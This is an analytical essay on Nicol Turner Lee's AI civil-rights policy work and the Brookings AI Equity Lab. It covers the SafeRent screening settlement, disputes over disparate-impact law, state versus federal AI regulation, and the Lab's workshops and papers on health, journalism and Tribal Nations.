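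So a tenant can open a case without seeing inside the algorithm, but winning takes more. When deciding whether a case can go ahead, a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, and Kelley left open whether credit history or something else caused any gap. She also dismissed the claims against SafeRent under the state's consumer protection law because the women had not alleged conduct bad enough to count as "unfair". Six days earlier, after a full trial, a judge in Connecticut had rejected the fair housing claims in another case against the same company, under its former name, because the evidence did not show that it had made housing unavailable. That case concerned a different screening product, but it shows that a legal duty can be hard to enforce.

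At a trial in Massachusetts, SafeRent would probably have argued that credit history predicts unpaid rent. Louis could have proposed an alternative score that counts the voucher. Vouchers pay more than 73% of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented her.

Neither argument reached a jury because SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) gives the court five years to supervise the settlement and states that the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. For five years, SafeRent must require landlords who want an applicant scored to certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that if the company develops another score, a third party acceptable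 to the plaintiffs must validate it.

The settlement covered two groups, both made up of voucher holders, so Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers got no payment. The voucher claim came from a Massachusetts law against discrimination by source of income, which the Fair Housing Act does not cover. The case is therefore good evidence for Turner Lee's later view that states need room to legislate.

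She used the SafeRent case for a different purpose at a Brookings event that December. According to the uncorrected transcript, Brookings' *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical* (2024), she said "it was discovered" that SafeRent was denying Black applicants based on their race and income. No court found that. The women argued that a score built on credit history hurt Black and Hispanic renters, whether or not anybody looked at their race. Their claim supports her argument better than her own account does, because it describes harm that a law against intentional discrimination would miss.

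### From voluntary remedies to enforcement

Turner Lee told Congress in 2019 that it should promote self-regulation and sometimes reward it. By the end of 2022, her Center was more skeptical of self-regulation. Shortly after the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five nonbinding principles for automated systems, she moderated a panel on it, Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s blueprint*, a commentary that draws on the panel, calls self-regulation insufficient, partly because companies often profit from keeping AI opaque. It suggests that legislation might be the only way to enforce the rights.

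The commentary proposes a White House commission to examine whether the old civil rights laws still work in digital settings. It favors separate rules for fields such as housing and health care over a single law like the EU's AI Act. It also criticizes the Blueprint for leaving out law enforcement, where facial recognition can lead to false arrests. That is a serious gap in a framework about rights, and the three statutes in the 2019 proposal, as the report describes them, would not fill it.

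In testimony to a House subcommittee on September 17, 2025, Turner Lee emphasized enforcing civil rights laws more than rewriting them. She said the country already relies on fair housing, credit and employment laws to protect people from AI. She overstated what these laws do when she said they make it "explicitly unlawful" for AI to deny people opportunities regardless of who they are. A lender may still reject anyone for a lawful reason, and the main statutes were written long before anyone used AI to make such decisions.

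More specifically, Turner Lee wanted humans to oversee automated decisions, and companies to disclose those decisions and open them to audit. She also wanted Congress to give the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enough money and AI experts. In 2023 the Bureau had told lenders that using a complicated model does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for denying credit. Such explanations help people challenge decisions. Louis could challenge her score because the rejection letter mentioned it.

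She also asked Congress to leave states free to act. Her best example was a $2.5 million settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student loan company whose automated lending models had allegedly disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. Another example, a Texas settlement, concerned advertised accuracy and has little bearing on discrimination. It was with Pieces Technologies, which supplied the software, although she said that Texas had held hospitals accountable for using AI that made deceptive claims.

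### Quotas and the federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order's central argument, that the doctrine "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in "racial balancing". This argument has some merit. Proving that a test is necessary costs money, and the outcome is uncertain. An employer might find it cheaper to adjust the results until the groups match, which is easy in software because an operator can set a different cutoff for each group in a line of code.

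Defenders answer that the doctrine never required equal results. The 1971 opinion rejects preferences for any group, and an employer can keep a rule that it proves necessary, however large the gap in results. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. Adjusting scores by race would also risk a claim of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results.

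An employer therefore faces legal risk with or without quotas. That supports the complaint about cost, but it also makes quotas a poor way to avoid lawsuits. The SafeRent settlement imposed no quota, and counting vouchers in a score would add a fact about rent without using race. Turner Lee did not address the quota argument in her 2025 written testimony, though she cited a Brookings article by Chiraag Bains that calls disparate impact doctrine key to preventing AI discrimination. The 2019 report's narrow safe harbor for bias testing would be one useful response.

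The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending lawsuits and existing court settlements, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). It also directed the attorney general to repeal or amend the disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which covers federally funded programs. The Justice Department removed its own disparate-impact rules in December 2025. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private citizens from suing under such rules, so only the government could enforce them.

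A president cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court by executive order, so the order left workers and tenants free to bring their own cases. But they can no longer count on the kind of federal support that Louis had. Protection in lending is more vulnerable because the doctrine there rests partly on agency regulations, which an administration can rewrite. Turner Lee's emphasis on enforcement looks well judged, though more funding would not help an agency much if its leaders have orders not to bring cases.

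### Fifty sets of rules

At the September 2025 hearing, Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, asked for a ten-year pause on state and local AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025) quotes her as saying that companies "cannot compete when there are a thousand different potential laws" to comply with. Her association represents more than 1,200 companies, some of them startups. Differing laws do impose costs, especially on small firms. A company that sells hiring software nationwide may need an audit for New York City and different notices elsewhere.

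Turner Lee replied that states were filling a gap left by the federal government. She counted more than 100 AI measures in 38 states that year and stressed that both Republican and Democratic states had acted. Neither her count nor Fabrizio's figure of a thousand potential laws is a good measure of the actual burden, since state AI laws cover everything from chatbots to deepfakes. The two witnesses agreed that Congress should act on privacy. A strong federal law on automated decisions could satisfy both of them, but a pause alone would give companies uniform rules mostly by leaving people with fewer protections. People would lose more if the pause also blocked general civil rights laws, such as the one that protected Louis's voucher.

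Congress had dropped a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill that July, but the administration has also tried other routes. Its AI Action Plan proposed steering AI funding away from states with "burdensome" rules. Turner Lee warned that this term was vague enough to discourage states from legislating at all. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the April 2025 order had already asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 another order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. The administration still needs Congress or a court to cancel a state law, because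 these orders cannot do so by themselves.

Two state laws that took effect on January 1, 2026 treat unintentional discrimination by AI differently. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a proxy for one. Texas forbids people to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate, and specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A hiring tool that unintentionally screens out Black applicants could break the Illinois law and comply with the Texas one, though federal employment law applies in both states. Fabrizio's complaint about a patchwork fits this case well, but any national rule would have to choose between the two approaches, and Turner Lee and the administration disagree over the same question of effects and intent.

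### Superintelligence and present harms

Turner Lee also warned the subcommittee against letting the race toward superintelligence distract from problems that AI already causes. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had predicted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in all areas, within a few years. She countered by citing experts who doubted that it would come soon, if at all. In one survey, more than three quarters of the responding members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought current methods were unlikely to produce it. She added that companies define the term differently and that the technology's specific benefits are unclear.

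Doubts about the speed of AI progress have held up poorly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Others expect a much longer wait. In a spring 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert said 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Even that is an estimate of when such AI will arrive, so it gives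 little reason to set the question aside.

Her claim about priorities does not depend on those doubts. A bad score can keep someone from getting an apartment whether general intelligence arrives in 2027 or never. She also told Congress that protections would matter more as companies built more autonomous systems with greater or unusual risks. Audits and human oversight could help with both those risks and present harms. But if very capable AI may be close, she can no longer defend her priorities by suggesting that the larger danger is remote, and would need to argue that present harms deserve attention alongside it.

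Civil rights law can address only some of the harms AI causes. Disparate impact analysis compares how a practice affects different groups, so it doesn't cover an AI system that harms everyone equally.

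## The AI Equity Lab's aims, methods and publications

The AI Equity Lab has a broader aim than civil rights law. Turner Lee wants AI that does not discriminate, and she wants the people it affects to have a say in its design and use. She explained both goals in a December 2024 talk at Brookings, *Why an equity lens is critical in the design and deployment* (2024, uncorrected transcript).

### Equity, equality and fairness

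Equity in this sense requires more than equal treatment. A pulse oximeter works the same way on everyone, estimating blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. But melanin interferes with the light, so the device can overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin, and some of them then get inadequate care. Damon Hewitt, who heads the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told the audience that equity is superior to equality because equality assumes a formal fifty-fifty split.

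Equity can also differ from the statistical measures of fairness in the COMPAS dispute. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software matched a 2015 photo of her to a suspect. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow who studies journalism, warned against assuming that equity means improving the software until it makes equally few mistakes about every group. Accurate facial recognition on street cameras could make it harder for anyone to protest freely. The software could pass every statistical test even though the people being filmed never agreed to its use.

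Turner Lee replied that people who don't want to improve such a system may still be subject to it. She saw the underlying question as who has the power to decide how a system works and where it goes. Hewitt favored reducing harm where possible, while Radsch thought that approach took the systems too much for granted.

Giving people a say partly answers a question the 2019 report left open about who should choose between conflicting measures of fairness. But the people affected may disagree, since defendants want fewer false flags and people who fear becoming victims of crime want fewer missed cases. Turner Lee's talk doesn't settle whose view should prevail, or whether having a say includes the right to refuse.

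### Starting from the sector

Turner Lee said she devised the Lab on the back of a napkin in December 2023. Brookings dates the launch to 2023, although the Lab's health paper gives 2024. Her co-chair is Renee Cummings, who teaches data science at the University of Virginia.

The Lab starts from a sector, such as health care, and brings its practitioners together with technologists. Turner Lee reasons that these sectors existed before AI and already have rules and experienced people. She said people in health care want to know how to interpret HIPAA (the US medical privacy law) now, but that nobody there wants to rewrite it. She also pointed out that Washington had gone four or five years without regulating AI, and that hospitals, lenders and school suppliers use it as well as the big technology companies.

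Radsch saw a limit to this approach. A few companies control most of the computing power, data and talent that everyone else depends on, so a workshop on hospitals or schools can influence how people use a model much more than how a company builds one.

### The plan and the record

*The AI Equity Lab* (Turner Lee, 2023), a December 2023 slide presentation, outlines plans for workshops in six areas, which would lead to short policy briefs and then a longer report on the common themes. Turner Lee also planned a "Hidden Figures" directory of experts whom policymakers and the media tend to overlook. The name recalls the book and film about Katherine Johnson, a Black mathematician at NASA who was little known until old age.

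| Planned in December 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Health care | Four online sessions in fall 2024 and a paper in March 2025 |
| Education | A workshop of about 70 people in 2024, but apparently no paper |
| Criminal justice | Conflicting accounts of whether a group met, and apparently no paper |
| Employment, housing and voting | Not among the areas in which, by Turner Lee's account in December 2024, the Lab had convened experts |
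| Comprehensive report in spring 2024 | Not among the work she listed in December 2024 |
| Directory of experts | Still to come, according to the Lab's web page in June 2026 |

The Lab also added journalism, which was not one of the six areas.

In her December 2024 talk, Turner Lee promised papers on journalism, health care and education within about two weeks. The journalism paper came out on December 23 and the health paper the following March. She had warned that the education paper was hard to write because there was so much to say. She also introduced Hewitt as a member of the Lab's working group on criminal justice, but a footnote in the health paper describes a convening on that subject as forthcoming.

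The missing directory is more surprising, because compiling it requires no agreement on policy and would directly serve the Lab's aims. Brookings describes it as a way for journalists, officials and others to find experts from underrepresented groups.

The education workshop seems to have produced useful discussion even without a paper. It brought together teachers, school administrators, nonprofits, funders and technologists. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, explained some AI basics. According to Brookings, a public webinar on July 25 covered the promise of personalized teaching and the danger of repeating past surveillance and profiling.

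Kevin Johnstun of the US Department of Education recalled that workshop participants debated how much transparency schools could expect from very large models. They also wanted wider AI literacy so that teachers and developers could understand each other. His department's guidance calls for developers to design products with educators, and for schools to ask first whether they need AI. He thought software for detecting AI-written essays could damage a teacher's relationship with students, and suggested not using an automated system "when a relationship is what you need."

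### Health care

*Health and AI* (Turner Lee, Simmons and Crawford, 2025) describes a working group of 14 experts. Its appendix lists 16 names, including the two moderators, Michael Crawford of Howard University and Malaika Simmons of a health research nonprofit. The others included people from patient advocacy groups, universities and the drug company Takeda.

At the December event, Turner Lee said the group had more than 20 people, including health insurers and community clinics, and Crawford added that one of the world's largest technology companies took part. The published list shows no insurer, clinic or company of that size, though it omits one member's employer. It also identifies nobody as a patient. Patient advocates can represent patients, but under the Lab's own idea of equity, the people affected should take part themselves.

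The group's main concern was that AI could widen gaps in health care if some patients are missing from the training data or can't get online. The paper supports this mostly with earlier research. For example, about 77 million Americans live with a shortage of primary care providers. Some models have also required patients of color to have more severe symptoms than white patients before recommending the same treatment, such as heart surgery or a kidney transplant.

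The pulse oximeter is a weaker example of bias in AI. The paper calls the devices "AI-enabled" but also mentions decades of research on the problem. The problem comes from the way melanin affects light, so more diverse training data would not necessarily fix it.

There are seven recommendations:

- expand broadband and other infrastructure
- have public health workers teach people about AI
- involve patients from different groups throughout design and use
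- check the data behind health models
- be open about a model's limits
- do more research
- set up governance boards with diverse members

Most of these are too general to test, and the paper acknowledges that many depend on money and political will. It is more specific in places, saying for example that developers should be ready to pay community members for their expertise.

The paper also proposes a public "AI governance scorecard", which a governance board would write with community leaders. Manufacturers would meet community representatives every quarter, or as often as the board decides, to discuss concerns about data. The paper doesn't specify what the scorecard should measure. In a hypothetical example, a hospital compares an oxygen monitor's readings with blood tests for 1,000 patients with low oxygen. The monitor misses low oxygen in 20 of 500 patients with lighter skin and 60 of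 500 with darker skin. The scorecard would report miss rates of 4% and 12%, so a clinic could see the difference before buying the monitor.

A large hospital could probably do this if it recorded skin tone. A small clinic would struggle. The working group noted that storing and analyzing data costs too much for many small providers. The bigger problem is that nobody has to publish a scorecard, and the manufacturer with the worst results has the most reason to refuse. New York City's hiring law produced few public audits even though it required them. A large hospital system could put some pressure on manufacturers by refusing to buy any product without a scorecard.

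### Journalism

Brookings' *Journalism needs better representation to counter AI* (2024) draws on a July 2024 roundtable of news staff, librarians, academics, policymakers and technologists, but doesn't name the participants. Its main concern is that newsrooms are adopting AI while cutting staff, and that journalists of color are losing their jobs at a higher rate. It cites a 2022 survey in which people of color made up 42% of laid-off journalists but only 17% of the workforce. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so the survey provides little evidence about generative AI. The paper also gives no sample size, and the results of a survey of people who lost their jobs depend heavily on who chooses to answer.

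The argument about training data is more original. Language models learn partly from news, and Radsch told the December event that most of that news comes from American outlets in large liberal cities. The Black press is much less represented, though its archives are extensive. *The Afro*, a Baltimore newspaper, began digitizing its collection of more than a million items with Google in 2011. If AI companies can train on such archives for free, a newspaper already short of money gets nothing for decades of work.

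The participants recommended fairer hiring, more training in AI, and common standards or a style guide for using it. They also suggested that smaller outlets form consortiums. Radsch described how one could work for Black newspapers, which would pool their reporting in a system that a chatbot could search when answering a question. This might help them bargain with AI companies, since few could afford to sue as *The New York Times* has. But it would work only if AI companies had to pay or thought the material was worth paying for. The roundtable produced no estimate of the material's value.

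The paper's case for hiring journalists from marginalized communities is that they may notice misinformation or stereotypes that AI misses. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it by comparing newsrooms. It also criticizes newsrooms' growing dependence on Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which donate to Brookings.

### AI safety outside the West

Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at Brookings, led the Lab's international work and launched its series on AI safety and the "global majority". The term refers to people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other places outside the West, who make up most of the world's population. At the opening webinar in February 2025 (transcript in Brookings, 2025), she argued that discussions of AI safety tend to favor Western perspectives and technical risks while neglecting wider social harms and cultural differences. As a result, she said, AI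 systems work badly in unfamiliar settings and reinforce existing biases.

Testing is one way this could happen. Developers are most likely to fix the failures they look for, so a model tested mainly in English can pass and still mislead people who speak other languages. Anyone can check this part of the argument by running the same tests in several languages.

The page for Brookings' series *AI Safety and the Global Majority* lists an article on how the environmental impact of AI infrastructure conflicts with the needs of Pacific Island nations. This kind of social harm can occur even when a model works exactly as its developers intended, so testing the model would not reveal it.

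Both points are good reasons to broaden AI safety, but they don't show that technical risks deserve less attention. A dangerous failure in a widely used model could hurt people in both Nairobi and New York. Okolo's work in the series fits this view, since she co-wrote a May 2025 piece on building capacity for AI safety and security in Africa. The series also held an event on Southeast Asia that August. Okolo has since left, according to Brookings' *Chinasa T. Okolo*.

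### Tribal Nations and other recent work

The Lab's project page at Brookings lists two later pieces that Turner Lee co-wrote. She wrote the first, dated December 11, 2025, with Brooke Tanner and Josie Stewart. The second, dated February 17, 2026, would give people more control over AI than the health paper would.

In *Avoiding the next digital divide*, Gray, Satterfield and colleagues (2026) argue that the 575 federally recognized Tribal Nations in the United States should govern AI as part of their sovereignty. Each nation would decide how others may collect, store and share its data, and what software may operate on its lands. They give historical reasons, including a diabetes study in which researchers took blood samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe that were later used in unrelated genetic studies. The tribe sued in 2004 and eventually won a settlement. Its complaint was about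 consent, which a better-balanced data set would not have addressed.

The paper draws on a one-day conference in September 2025 with 200 attendees, most of whom came from or represented Tribal Nations. In a survey, 84% of them said they already used AI. People who attend a conference on AI are probably more likely to use it than others, so this figure doesn't show how common AI use is in tribal communities.

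Some uses looked promising, such as the Cherokee Nation's assistant, which brings together court decisions and executive orders from scattered sources. But a fluent Navajo speaker who tested ChatGPT found that it mispronounced real words and presented invented ones as real. Errors like these could do lasting damage to a language with few remaining teachers. The authors also used an AI tool, NotebookLM, to summarize the conference transcripts, although they warn about invented answers.

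Their first recommendation is that before adopting AI, a tribe should list its data and identify what is too sensitive to put into a model, such as health records. A tribal government could begin this without waiting for Congress or an AI company, though it would need staff time and some expertise.

In November 2026, Turner Lee interviewed Vilas Dhar about inclusive AI and how to fund it for the Brookings podcast episode *Who decides the future of AI?* Brookings and the NAACP, the civil rights organization, scheduled a discussion of AI in patient care for Black communities, *Can AI build more shared power and trust in health*, for December 2, 2026. *Building a Healthier Future* (2025), a paper the NAACP published with the drug company Sanofi, describes growing interest in AI among NAACP branches and calls for equity in the design and governance of health AI.

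### What the workshops can show

Workshops can reveal problems that would not appear in a data set. Crawford told the December audience about a patient who agreed to join a digital health trial only because Crawford had worked to earn his trust. Enrollment figures would show that he took part, but not what had kept him from joining earlier.

But a story like this can't show how common a problem is, and discussing a remedy can't establish whether it works. The health group did not seek consensus, and its members spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed, so readers can't tell how many members supported a recommendation. Crawford reported that the group's three most common words for AI and health equity changed from "potential", "misunderstood" and "inevitable" to "inclusive", "innovation" and "impactful". The sessions may have made people more hopeful, but this change isn't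 evidence that care improved.

Johnstun made much the same point about education, saying that many ideas in educational technology had seemed certain to work until evaluations found no significant difference. He thought evidence was especially important for equity because something that works in one school may fail in another. The Lab could use its workshops to choose what to test and then work with researchers on a trial. The child welfare studies in Allegheny County show how much such follow-up can add.

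The number of participants is unclear. The event page lists more than 60 experts, while Turner Lee said more than 100 in her talk that day. She also said 70 people attended the education workshop alone, so the first two figures probably measure different things.

Federal staff took part in the Lab's education work, which is its clearest documented connection with government. This gave officials a chance to hear from teachers, but it doesn't show that any agency changed a policy because of the Lab. At the December event, Hewitt mentioned Senator Ed Markey's AI civil rights bill, but the model for that bill came from the Lawyers' Committee. The journalism paper got some attention in the trade press, including a summary by MediaPost.

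### Objections to equity as a goal

Turner Lee told the December audience that she did not mean equity as a politicized concept. She knew many people saw it as one, and was unsure how the incoming Trump administration would treat it. In her 2023 slides, she had committed the Lab to opposing racism and colonialism in AI. Those goals may be worthwhile, but they are hard to separate from politics.

An audience member, Bob Wyman, objected to correcting a model's learned bias by adding a "pro equity bias", saying that Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump would define equity very differently. He also worried about trust, because people can roughly guess the biases a model learned from the web but not those a committee added. When chatbots refused to discuss election candidates, for example, he said users became aware that someone they didn't know had decided what they could ask.

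Turner Lee answered that she was talking about data, not political speech. She said data can reflect well-documented inequalities, such as unequal access to jobs or exposure to pollution, and that developers should bring in people who can recognize them. She compared this to a researcher checking whether a study has too few people from some group.

Her answer works well for a medical device, because a blood test can show whether a reading is wrong for some patients. It works less well when people disagree about the right output, as they might over which newspapers a chatbot should rely on. Radsch acknowledged that attempts to correct bias can go wrong, citing an image generator that produced Black Founding Fathers and Black Nazis. She recommended more openness about where a model's data and answers come from. That would partly address Wyman's concern about hidden manipulation, though people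 would still disagree about what equity requires.
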